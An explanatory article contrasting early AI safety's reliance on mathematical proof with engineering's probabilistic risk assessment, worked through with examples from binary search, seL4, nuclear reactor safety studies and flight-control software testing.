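# Early AI safety's preference for provable guarantees over probabilistic risk assessment

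## Proof and residual risk: two standards of safety

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Its first organised community formed around 2000, centred on the Singularity Institute (since 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI). Its members worried about an AI that could rewrite its own code and soon surpass the people who built it. From about 2001 to 2016, they sought assurance that such an AI would stay safe mainly from mathematical proof and decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation had settled on a different standard. They reduce risk with margins and layers of protection, estimate how much remains, and accept it.

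It is unclear how strongly the community preferred proof. According to MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), MIRI's staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly" because readers took it for a promise of certainty. But earlier that year, Self-Aware Systems' *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013) recommended proof as the best current technique for guaranteeing safety.

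The choice between the two standards remained after the early period. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple (2023) suggested to ARIA, a British research agency, that combining scientific world-models with mathematical proofs may be the way to make powerful AI safe. ARIA moved this work into a different programme area in August 2026. The textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) treated AI safety as part of safety engineering and drew its lessons from aeroplanes and nuclear plants.

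### What a proof establishes

A formal proof (or formal verification) is a deduction, often machine-checked, that a system's design or code satisfies a precisely stated property. A specification is the precise statement of what the system must do or never do, and a proof covers only what the specification contains.

Binary search, a program of fewer than twenty lines, shows how this works. It looks up a target number in a sorted list. Two markers, low and high, mark the ends of the part of the list where the target could still be. On each pass, the program computes the midpoint, (low + high) / 2 rounded down, and compares the entry there with the target. If the entry is too small, low moves to just above the midpoint. If it is too large, high moves to just below the midpoint. If the entry matches the target, the program returns its position. If low passes high, the program reports that the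 target is absent.

The specification is that the program must return a correct position or correctly report absence. The proof rests on an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. Here the invariant is that if the number is in the list, it lies between low and high. This is true at the start, when the markers enclose the whole list. Each pass preserves it, since in a sorted list everything before a too-small entry is also too small. Because the midpoint always lies between the markers, each pass discards at least one entry, so the search must end. The argument covers lists of every length without anyone running the program, which testing cannot do. One bad case can refute a program, but showing that it is correct takes an argument, as a quiz on binary search in Communications of the ACM illustrates.

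The computer scientist Jon Bentley proved a version of binary search correct in his textbook *Programming Pearls*, and then tested it. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that it contained an error that went unnoticed for two decades. Bloch, an engineer at Google, had written the same error into Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years until it broke someone's program.

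The fault is in the midpoint calculation. An ordinary Java integer has 32 bits and cannot exceed 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. Suppose low is 1.2 billion and high is 1.5 billion. Their sum, 2.7 billion, is too large to store, so the machine subtracts 2³² and gets −1,594,967,296. Halving that gives a negative list position, which does not exist, so the program crashes. This can happen only with lists of about a billion entries or more, which were inconceivable in the 1980s, so no test Bentley could have run would have found it.

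The deduction is sound for mathematical integers, which have no upper limit, but it fails for machine integers. With a better model, proof catches the mistake easily. Erkok, in *Documentation.SBV.Examples.BitPrecise.BrokenSearch*, modeled the same midpoint line with 32-bit integers, and an automatic checker reported the overflow. (In 2008 a reader pointed out that the C language standard did not guarantee that one of Bloch's proposed fixes would work.) A proof establishes a property of a model under assumptions, but it does not establish how well the model fits the machine. A guarantee in this sense is an assurance that a stated property holds in every case that the stated assumptions cover.

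The same holds for far more ambitious proofs. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart, and its developers have a machine-checked proof that extends down to its C code. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what they still take on trust. They assume that about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors are correct, and that about 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a proper state. They also assume that the hardware works as modelled, and that devices able to write directly to memory are either absent or behave correctly. The developers regard the list as an advantage, since a doubter can examine a few small items instead of many thousands of lines of code. They worry more about these assumptions than about an error in the proof. They concede that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain,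 and that other methods must validate them. For example, the proof's predictions no longer apply if a cosmic ray flips a bit of memory.

### The engineer's vocabulary

Safety engineers start by considering possible harm. *Safety aspects* (2014), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. In a pressure vessel, a tank that holds gas or liquid well above atmospheric pressure, the hazard is the compressed contents. If the vessel cracks, it may leak, which can poison or suffocate people nearby, or rupture, which OSHA, the American workplace-safety agency, describes as potentially much more catastrophic. An engineer therefore has to weigh how often each would happen and how bad it would be.

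Residual risk is the risk that remains after safety measures and that somebody knowingly accepts. ISO and IEC hold that every product has some. They define safety as freedom from intolerable risk, and what counts as tolerable depends on society's current values and on cost, among other things. They advise writers of standards to avoid the word "safe" where possible, because the public takes it as an assurance that there is no risk. They prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet".

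They also rank the remedies, putting inherently safe design first, ahead of guards and instructions to users, because guards can fail and users may ignore instructions. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) uses *inherently safe* in a strong sense, to mean that the designer excludes the hazard from the system and so doesn't need to control it. For example, a plant that can operate at ordinary pressure needs no pressure vessel. Inherently safe design is the part of safety engineering closest in spirit to proof, and it doesn't involve estimating odds.

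When a hazard can't be removed, engineers add a safety margin, or capacity beyond the greatest load or stress they expect. In an invented example, a type of vessel bursts at 30 bar on average, and the highest pressure a vessel meets in service is 15 bar on average, so the safety factor (strength divided by load) is two. But weld quality and peak pressure vary from vessel to vessel. TU Delft's *Probabilistic Design* explains that once strength and load can vary, there is a definite probability of failure. If both follow independent bell curves, with standard deviations of 3 bar for strength and 4 bar for load, the gap between them averages 15 bar with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 bar. A vessel bursts when its gap falls below zero, which is three standard deviations below the average and happens to about one vessel in 740. If both standard deviations double, the safety factor is still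 two, but about one vessel in 15 bursts.

So a margin does not fix a probability, but it has another use. In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) pointed out that engineers use their strategies for safe design partly to cope with hazards that cannot be given a meaningful probability, such as a kind of defect that no one has thought of. In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) compared safety factors with calculated probabilities and judged the two complementary. They argued that in most applications, uncertainty prevents the calculation from yielding an objective probability of failure. Much ordinary engineering practice is therefore like proof in that it does not rest on a probability of failure.

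Defence in depth means arranging several fallible barriers so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. On a pressure vessel, a relief device opens before the pressure climbs more than 10 per cent above the allowed maximum. Virginia Tech's laboratory rules, *Small and Large Scale Vessels*, call for frequent tests of relief valves and forbid staff to install another valve between the relief valve and the vessel, presumably because someone might close it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies the same idea to reactors. Under its *Defense in depth*, nobody may rely exclusively on a single layer, however robust, and the layers include emergency response. NRC (2016) justified this partly on the grounds that even an anticipated event may unfold in ways engineers did not predict.

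Designers still have to judge how many layers are enough. Johnson notes in *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* that it is hard to know, for example, whether two emergency cooling systems are enough for a reactor core or whether there should be three or four. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is one way to decide. It calculates how likely and how severe accidents are from the failure probabilities of a system's parts and barriers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that pressure in the vessel runs too high once in ten years and that each of two relief valves sticks one time in a hundred. If the valves fail independently, both stick during an overpressure once in 100,000 years.

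The weak point in that estimate is the assumption that the valves fail independently. In a common-cause failure, one cause defeats several supposedly separate parts or barriers at once. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *DIBs on Nuclear Power Plant Safety* gives the example of several clock radios set for an important morning, all plugged into the wall, that fail together in a power cut. If residue in the vessel clogs both valves together even one time in a thousand, the expected rate of failure rises about elevenfold, to roughly once in 9,000 years. An analyst who overlooked the residue could not detect the error from the arithmetic.

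In a 1995 policy statement, quoted in NRC (1999), American regulators called for wider use of PRA in ways that complement the older deterministic rules and support defence in depth.

### Target, evidence and recovery

Arguments about proof and risk tend to run together three questions. How safe must a system be? How could anyone know that it is? What happens after a failure? It helps to have a word for each: target, evidence, recovery. (They differ from the questions that define risk in NRC's *Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA)*, namely what can go wrong, how likely it is and with what consequences.)

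For the pressure vessel, the target might be a maximum yearly chance of rupture. The evidence would come from tests of the steel, inspections, the record of similar vessels and calculations like those above. Recovery would include the blast wall, the evacuation plan and an inquiry afterwards to improve later designs.

Proof is compatible with accepting a residual risk, because proof is a kind of evidence and accepting a risk is a decision about the safety target. An engineer can tolerate a one-in-a-million chance of disaster and use a proof to help show that the design meets that target. Even with a proof, there is still a risk that the specification left something out or that the hardware does not match the model. A demanding target does not by itself require proof either, since a very large safety margin might meet it.

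The real conflict arises in two narrower circumstances. The first is when the target is so strict that no feasible amount of testing could show that a system meets it. The second is when a system could make an unrecoverable error, after which nobody could correct it or try again. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* uses the term "safe fail" for the opposite case, a system that remains safe when it fails in its intended operation. If an unrecoverable error is possible, the target has to be stricter because the harm is larger, and the evidence is worse because nobody can learn from the accidents that matter most. Whether advanced AI is like this is a factual question, which a preference for mathematical or statistical methods can't settle.

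### The early AI safety community

The people around the Singularity Institute believed that it was. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000, according to Burden (2023) in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, or co-founded it in 2001, according to Edge's *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky*. At first he meant to build a safe advanced AI there, and the institute only later turned to the safety problems that anyone's AI would raise. Yudkowsky called the goal Friendly AI, meaning an AI whose goals benefit humans and continue to do so as it grows more capable.

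This thinking drew on an idea from the mathematician I. J. Good. A machine that surpassed every human at intellectual work would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The community expected this to happen fast, through self-modification, in which an AI rewrites its own code or design, possibly many times in succession. In Yudkowsky's default scenario, as Burden quotes him, the first such AI to exceed human ability would have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". Nobody could count on being able to switch off such a machine and correct its goals.

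The community was small, and much of its discussion took place online. An early venue was SL4, a mailing list on superhuman AI and the future. *The SIAI Voice* (2004), a Singularity Institute newsletter sent to the list, reads like a small charity's bulletin, with thanks to the donors of March and April and a call for volunteers next to an update on the AI project. The blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong later became central hubs for discussing rationality and AI risk, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The institute's first workshop on logic, probability and reflection, in November 2012, had four participants, according to MIRI (2013): Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of Berkeley, and two Google employees, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász.

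Two months later the institute changed its name, which MIRI (2013) attributed to an agreement to avoid confusion with Singularity University. In the same year it shifted effort from public outreach to the mathematics of Friendly AI. Yudkowsky's profile at Edge mentions the kind of result he wanted, a "reflective decision theory" for agents that keep stable preferences while rewriting their own source code. Even so, the institute did not rely entirely on getting the design right, as *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* lists a section on "Error-Tolerant Agent Designs".

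None of these people had a self-improving AI to examine, and Burden describes the field's work before 2014 as largely theoretical. *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering* defended early safety work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. It noted that computer-security researchers had studied covert channels, hidden routes by which a system can leak information, decades before anyone saw one in real-world use. The essay left open whether early work on AGI safety would prove useful in the same way.

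A pressure-vessel engineer can burst a few test pieces and look up how often valves stick. For a self-improving AI, there were no failure rates to put into a PRA and no accidents to study, which makes deduction look attractive. But the lack of an actual system also hindered proof, because a proof needs a specification and a model of the system, and nobody had yet designed the machine to be modeled.

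## Nuclear reactors: from the worst credible accident to calculated probabilities

Nuclear engineers, too, once had no accidents to count. In 1957 no commercial power reactor was running in the United States, but Congress was preparing a law on compensation for reactor accidents and wanted to know how bad one could be. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that the worst case could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Such an accident would require a sudden loss of cooling water and the failure of both the emergency cooling and the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then licensed American reactors, polled experts and put the odds at around one in a million per reactor per year. It admitted that no one would "ever know the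 exact magnitude of this low probability".

### Licensing without probabilities

Regulators instead licensed reactors by the "maximum credible accident", a phrase that, according to Mounfield, remained common in the industry until the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. The applicant described the worst accident that experts thought could happen, then showed, on pessimistic assumptions, that the plant's safety systems would keep the public's radiation dose below a fixed limit. For one American test reactor in 1965, this accident required the cooling and shutdown systems to fail together. Designers did not have to provide for anything worse, because experts had judged it not credible.

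This is close to a guarantee in the sense used for proofs. Under stated assumptions, it covers only accidents up to the chosen one, so the protection depends on which accident the experts choose. The method also did not account for frequency, so a designer who made accidents rarer got no credit. In comments kept by the NRC, Oak Ridge National Laboratory raised a related concern about the AEC's draft rules for reactor sites. It welcomed a guide that would reduce guesswork but warned that strict limits could remove the incentive to develop inherently safer reactors.

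In 1967 F. R. Farmer, a safety specialist at the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, proposed to stop sorting accidents into credible and incredible. He drew a chart of the size and frequency of radioactive releases, with a sloping line marking the highest frequency allowed for each size. Small releases could happen fairly often, but a release ten times as large had to be more than ten times as rare. A designer had to show that the plant's accidents fell below the line.

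Under the old rule, regulators treated accidents beyond the worst credible one as if they would not happen. Farmer's line gave even a very large release an allowable frequency, so a regulator who adopted it stated and accepted a residual risk. Beattie (1975), in *Rationale of Reactor Site Selection for Public Safety*, calculated the highest risk that a reactor keeping to the line would pose to any member of the public. Beninson and Lindell, in *Critical Views on the Application of Some Methods for Evaluating Accident Probabilities*, agreed that such curves could mark certain foreseen risks as unacceptable. An accident that nobody has foreseen cannot be plotted on such a curve.

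### A small risk assessment, step by step

The first full-scale calculation began in 1972, when the US AEC commissioned a study under Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT. According to NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), some AEC officials wanted the study to prove reactors safe by comparing meltdowns with other catastrophes. In its instructions, the AEC was more cautious, warning that the results would be imprecise. Earlier calculations of this type had tended to produce failure rates so low that they contradicted common experience. The study took three years and about 70 person-years of work, and the NRC published it as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) (WASH-1400).

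Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with an initial failure and branches at each safety system, depending on whether the system works. A fault tree starts with a failed system and traces back to the combinations of smaller failures that could have caused it. Researchers later drew fault trees for superintelligent AI as well. The example below uses an invented plant and invented numbers but follows the study's steps.

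The calculation starts with an initiating event. Nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after the reactor shuts down, so the plant needs electricity to run its cooling pumps. Suppose the plant loses its grid connection once in ten years, a frequency of 0.1 per year.

The event tree comes next. Emergency generators can run the cooling pumps. If they fail, a pump driven by the reactor's own steam can still cool the core. If that fails too, the core melts, and only the containment can keep the radioactivity in. Three barriers that each work or fail give 2³ = 8 sequences, but some of these differ only in barriers that are never needed. If the emergency power works, for instance, the core stays cool and the other two barriers aren't needed. That leaves four sequences. Rasmussen's team pruned their trees the same way. One of their simplified examples began with 16 sequences, and they removed about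 half because no other safety system in it could work without electricity.

The analyst now uses a fault tree to calculate the chance that emergency power fails. Suppose the plant has two diesel generators, either of which can supply enough power, and both feed the pumps through one switchboard. Emergency power fails if both diesels fail, or if the switchboard fails. For an "and", the analyst multiplies the probabilities. For an "or", the analyst adds them, which is accurate enough when they are small. If each diesel fails to start one time in 100, both fail one time in 10,000, or 0.0001. If the switchboard also fails one time in 10,000, the total is 0.0002.

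In a real study the tree continues down to parts that have a failure record. Reactors had not run long enough to produce such a record for most parts, so the team used data from fossil-fuelled power stations and chemical plants, and raised the failure rates for parts that would face radiation or hot steam in an accident.

Finally, suppose the steam pump fails one time in 20, and the containment fails one time in ten after the core melts. Multiplying along each branch gives its yearly frequency.

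| What happens after the grid fails | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency power works | 0.1 × 0.9998 | about 0.1 |
| Power fails, steam pump works | 0.1 × 0.0002 × 0.95 | 0.000019 |
| Power and pump fail, containment holds | 0.1 × 0.0002 × 0.05 × 0.9 | 0.0000009 |
| Power, pump and containment all fail | 0.1 × 0.0002 × 0.05 × 0.1 | 0.0000001 |

The core melts in the last two rows, which have a combined frequency of once in a million years. Only the last row leads to a large release, with a frequency of once in ten million years. A full assessment repeats this calculation for every initiating event and adds the results.

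Most failure rates in the Reactor Safety Study had an uncertainty range that spanned a factor of 10 or 100. To see how widely the results could vary, the team had a computer repeatedly draw a random value for each rate from its range and calculate the result.

### When barriers fail together

The figure for the two diesels holds only if they fail independently. To allow for common-cause failure, analysts often use the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fixed fraction of each part's failures, called beta, comes from a cause that disables all the redundant parts at once.

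With a beta of 0.1, one diesel failure in ten disables both machines. The chance of a shared failure is then 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and the chance of two separate failures is (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.000081. The total is about 0.0011, eleven times the earlier figure. When the analyst adds the switchboard and recalculates, the estimate becomes one core melt in about 170,000 years instead of one in a million.

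The model also shows the limits of redundancy. If diesels failed independently, adding a third would make losing all of them a hundred times less likely. With a beta of 0.1, a third lowers the chance only from 0.0011 to 0.0010, because the shared failures disable it too.

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the grid. The reactors shut down and the emergency diesel generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami came over the sea wall and flooded diesels, switchboards and batteries. More diesels in the same basements would not have helped, because they would have flooded too. Only one of the site's 13 emergency diesels kept supplying power, and three reactor cores melted.

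The water at Fukushima disabled several kinds of equipment at once, which a beta for the diesels alone would not capture. Suppose a flood reaches the invented plant once in 1,000 years and disables the diesels, the switchboard and the steam pump. The core then melts about once in 1,000 years, however reliable each machine is on an ordinary day. An analyst who allowed for the shared diesel failures but left out the flood would underestimate the melt frequency by a factor of about 170.

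Rasmussen's team knew that assuming failures were independent could cause serious errors, and they searched their trees for shared parts, shared operators and shared maintenance. But their treatment of the remaining dependencies became notorious. In 1977 the NRC, which had taken over the licensing of reactors from the AEC, asked a group of the study's critics and defenders, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review it. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) took as an example the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, all fail to go in.

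For a lower bound, Rasmussen's team assumed that the rods fail independently, which gave a probability of one in a trillion. For an upper bound, they assumed that one in a hundred single-rod failures would make all the rods fail (a beta of 0.01), which gave one in a million. They then multiplied the bounds and took the square root, which gave one in a billion. An ordinary average would have been about 500 times higher. "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind," the reviewers wrote. They preferred an estimate from experience. During a test in Germany, operators had found a reactor's shutdown system inoperable, the only such case in 659 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for a year). On that evidence, the chance that the system would fail when needed was four to five times what the study had estimated.

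In March 1975, seven months before the final report came out, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama caused a real common-cause failure, disabling several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. After five and a half hours, the operators had lost control of all eleven relief valves, and the only water still reaching the reactor came from a small pump meant for another purpose. The operators repaired the valves in time.

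Rasmussen's team later calculated that the fire had a one in 300 chance of melting the core. The last four valves had failed because the tank of compressed air they shared ran out, but the team treated the time of their failure as random, with a 63 per cent chance that it would have come sooner. Lewis and colleagues remarked that by the same reasoning, a car that has gone 250 miles on one tank of fuel has a 15 per cent chance of going 500 on the next.

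### One in 20,000

The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, uncertain by a factor of five either way. For the 100 reactors the team expected in the United States by about 1980, this meant an average of one melt every 200 years. The team thought a typical melt would kill nobody in the short term, because the containment and the soil would trap most of the radioactivity. They put the chance of an accident that killed 1,000 people or more at one in 100 million per reactor per year. Across 100 reactors, such an accident was, by their estimates, as likely as a meteorite killing that many Americans.

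Rasmussen's team left it to a broader part of society to judge whether such a risk was acceptable. But comparing the risk with that from meteorites encourages readers to make that judgment. Lewis and colleagues complained that others had misused the study to judge whether reactors were acceptably safe. They blamed the executive summary, by far the most widely read part, for not stressing how uncertain the probabilities were.

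Lewis and colleagues could not say whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had made no allowance for operators who improvise, as those at Browns Ferry had, which biased the estimate upward. Their handling of common causes may have biased it downward. The reviewers were certain only that the error bounds were, in general, "greatly understated". The factor of five was too small, but they could not say what should replace it. Lewis said in a television interview, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that he thought Rasmussen agreed.

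Some on the industry's side agreed that the Reactor Safety Study understated its uncertainty. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* defended the study and argued that its average was most likely 12 times too high, but also found its error bars too narrow by a factor of 13.

By 1978 the largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt. If the true rate were one melt in 100 reactor-years, the chance of such a record would be only about 5 per cent, so a rate that high was doubtful. But the record was too short to distinguish a rate of one in 1,000 from one in 20,000. The rest of the claim depended on calculation, and Frank von Hippel, a member of the group, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that melts were much rarer than experience alone could show.

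In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall accident risk reliable. It kept the method, which Lewis and colleagues had judged sound and wanted the NRC to use more widely.

### Three Mile Island and the record

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, though the containment kept in nearly all the radioactivity.

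The accident cast doubt on the Reactor Safety Study's headline estimate. At one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt within 300 reactor-years is 1.5 per cent, and even at the pessimistic end of the study's range it is about 7 per cent. But the accident combined a routine disturbance, a small leak and human error, all of which the study had identified as important contributors to risk when much safety work concentrated on the rupture of a large pipe. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding.

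A single accident is weak evidence about a rate, and the argument continued. An article in the journal *Nuclear Technology*, *WASH-1400* (1981), compared the predicted core-melt probability with operating experience and concluded that it could not be an underestimate. Its data included US Navy reactors, whose relevance Lewis and colleagues had questioned.

The record up to Fukushima fitted the study's prediction less well. By early 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,000 reactor-years. At the predicted rate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number was 0.7. There had been three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or one in about 4,700 reactor-years. The chance of three or more at the predicted rate is about 3 per cent. The observed rate is just inside the pessimistic end of the study's range.

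If each melted core counts separately, however, there were five, or one in 2,800 reactor-years, which is outside the range. Whether to count three or five depends on how common causes are treated, since one wave led to the melting of three cores. The comparison is also rough, because Rasmussen's team had examined only two American reactors, and Chernobyl was a different type. It suggests that Lewis and colleagues were right about the uncertainty, but it doesn't show that later assessments of newer plants are wrong by the same factor.

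Regulators then stated how much risk they would tolerate. In 1986 the NRC adopted the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of accidental death for a person living near a plant. The Reactor Safety Study put an American's chance of dying in an accident in 1969 at one in 1,600, so the goal allows an added risk of about one in 1.6 million a year. In *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1992), Britain's Health and Safety Executive treated a yearly risk of death for members of the public as intolerable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between these levels, an operator had to keep reducing the risk as far as was reasonably practicable.

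### What the calculation leaves out

A PRA contains only the accidents its analysts have thought of. Rasmussen's team acknowledged that they could not prove their list complete, and Lewis and colleagues considered completeness in a mathematical sense impossible. The Union of Concerned Scientists objected that analysts assumed plants always obeyed the safety rules, although the industry reported more than a thousand violations a year. Analysts also assumed that plants had no design problems, although hundreds came to light every year, and that ageing caused no damage.

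The Reactor Safety Study checked a selection of safety equipment against its design specifications and raised the failure rates of equipment that fell short. It also accounted for mistakes in testing and maintenance. But raising the failure rate of a known part does not account for accidents in which no part fails.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, made accidents of this kind central to her criticism in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost in 1999. Most likely, its legs jolted as they unfolded, the sensors in them registered the jolt, and the software took the signal for a landing and shut off the engines while the craft was still well above the ground. The sensors and the software each worked as designed. Such an accident is hard to place in a fault tree made of broken parts, and no failure rate would have predicted it, because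 software doesn't wear out as a valve does.

Leveson argued that safety is a property of the whole system, including its managers and regulators, and that engineers should ask which controls keep the system within safe limits and how those controls could become inadequate. Budget cuts and schedule pressure can weaken several barriers over the same years, and the probability of that is hard to estimate. Her objection also applies to proof, since a proof that the lander's software met its specification would not have prevented the crash if the specification omitted the jolt.

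Defenders of PRA reply that its main value lies in ranking a plant's weaknesses. For one of the two reactors, Rasmussen's team traced the largest share of the melt risk to a problem with check valves, which let water flow in only one direction. Those valves were the first priority whether the total risk was one in 20,000 or one in 2,000, and by 1978 operators had dealt with the problem at the affected plants. Lewis and colleagues recommended using PRA for this kind of ranking, and advised against absolute probabilities where the data were poor. Analysts can also rank real events. As the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* explains, if inspectors find that an emergency pump has been broken for six months, analysts can set its chance of working to zero and recalculate the risk. In a ranking of incidents from 1969 to 1979, Three Mile Island came first and the Browns Ferry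 fire second.

This answers doubts about the failure rates well, because an error that inflates every sequence's probability equally leaves the order unchanged. It answers Leveson less well, because an accident missing from the trees is also missing from the ranking. The Reactor Safety Study did not identify fire as an important cause of accidents, even though the Browns Ferry fire happened before the final report appeared.

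The reply also leaves a regulator with only a ranking, which cannot show whether a plant meets a numerical target such as one in 1.6 million. The NRC dealt with this by combining calculated probabilities with engineering judgement and its older rules for margins and layers, an approach it called "risk-informed".

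## Flight-control software: where testing cannot supply the number

Aviation regulators, too, combine a number with older rules. Any failure that could destroy an aircraft must be "extremely improbable". In the European guidance, as the training company Sassofia (2024) paraphrases it, this means an average probability of no more than about 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, per flight hour. In other words, nobody expects such a failure during the whole operating life of all aircraft of one type.

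The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the figure comes from an objective of less than one accident in ten million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. If a large aircraft has 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, which is a round assumption, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or less than one in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure. Since an aircraft has many critical systems, they did not think this requirement unreasonable for each one.

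Under the older rule, designers must assume that any single part can fail during a flight, however unlikely the failure, and the aircraft must survive it. The US Federal Aviation Administration's circular *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) adds that relying on only one technique of safe design is seldom adequate.

The target of 10⁻⁹, as Littlewood and Strigini quoted it, excluded software faults. That mattered little while pilots moved the control surfaces through cables and hydraulics. But in the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, computers interpret the pilot's commands. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority had certified the A320, but according to *Design for Validation*, its head of avionics conceded that the authority could not vouch for the aircraft's software "to a fully verifiable level".

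### Why testing runs out

A software fault is present from the first day but causes a failure only when an input triggers it. In 1993 two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, pointed out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a program is in this sense either correct or incorrect. But inputs arrive in an unpredictable order during a flight, so failures occur at random and have a rate. If each input has a small chance p of triggering a failure, and the computer handles K inputs an hour, the failure rate is λ = Kp per hour. The chance of running for T hours without a failure is very nearly e^(−λT).

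Suppose a program runs for T hours in realistic conditions without failing. As with the 300 reactor-years without a core melt, the tester can rule out any failure rate, λ per hour, that would have given the program less than a 5 per cent chance of running that long without failing. That chance is 5 per cent when λT is about 3, so the test shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/T.

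| Failure-free testing | Total hours | Failure rate per hour is below |
|---|---|---|
| One computer for a year | 8,800 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Ten computers for a year | 88,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
| 100 computers for ten years | 8.8 million | 3 in 10 million |
| 10,000 computers for 34 years | 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, and the test would have to run three times that long. Ten computers running for a year would supply about 1/34,000 of the required time. A single failure during the test would make the bound worse.

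Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with a different statistical argument. They argued that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for T hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another T hours without failure. To give even odds on a million hours after a test of only a thousand, the observer essentially has to believe before the test that the program will run that long.

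Faster testing helps with systems that receive inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a program receives one input a day and a tester can check ten inputs a second, a little over a year of testing is enough for a target of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission. A flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs every second, so testing it at the same speed would take over a million years. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. But at that length, other doubts matter more, such as whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the outputs is correct.

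Another idea is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. After its first repair, one program failed on 98 per cent of inputs, and after its sixth on fewer than 0.1 per cent. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, leaving the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cited data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

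A programmer also cannot add a safety margin the way the designer of a pressure vessel can. A vessel that holds at 30 bar will hold at 20, but a program that handles an input of 30 correctly may still fail on an input of 20. This is because software failures come from particular combinations of events, not from too much of a measurable stress.

Software can still be extremely reliable. The Bell telephone network's switches, which contained complex software, reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But the evidence for this came from the record of many switches in use. Littlewood and Strigini claimed that even if designers achieved 10⁻⁹, they would not know it until the product had been used very extensively.

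### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Engineers build reliable hardware from unreliable parts by installing several copies and using the majority output. But identical copies of a program would all make the same mistake, so in N-version programming, separate teams write different programs from one specification, and the system uses the majority output.

Combining several programs is attractive because independent failures rarely coincide. Suppose each of three programs fails on one input in a million, which testing can establish. If they fail independently, a given pair fails together on one input in a trillion. There are three pairs, so at one input a second the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli stressed that this result depends on the assumption of independence. Without it, the probability of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about one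 in 100.

The best-known test of the assumption is an experiment that Knight and Leveson (the same Nancy Leveson who later criticised fault trees) published in 1986. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 tests. They then ran all 27 versions on a million inputs, chosen to imitate real use, and compared the results with those of a reference program.

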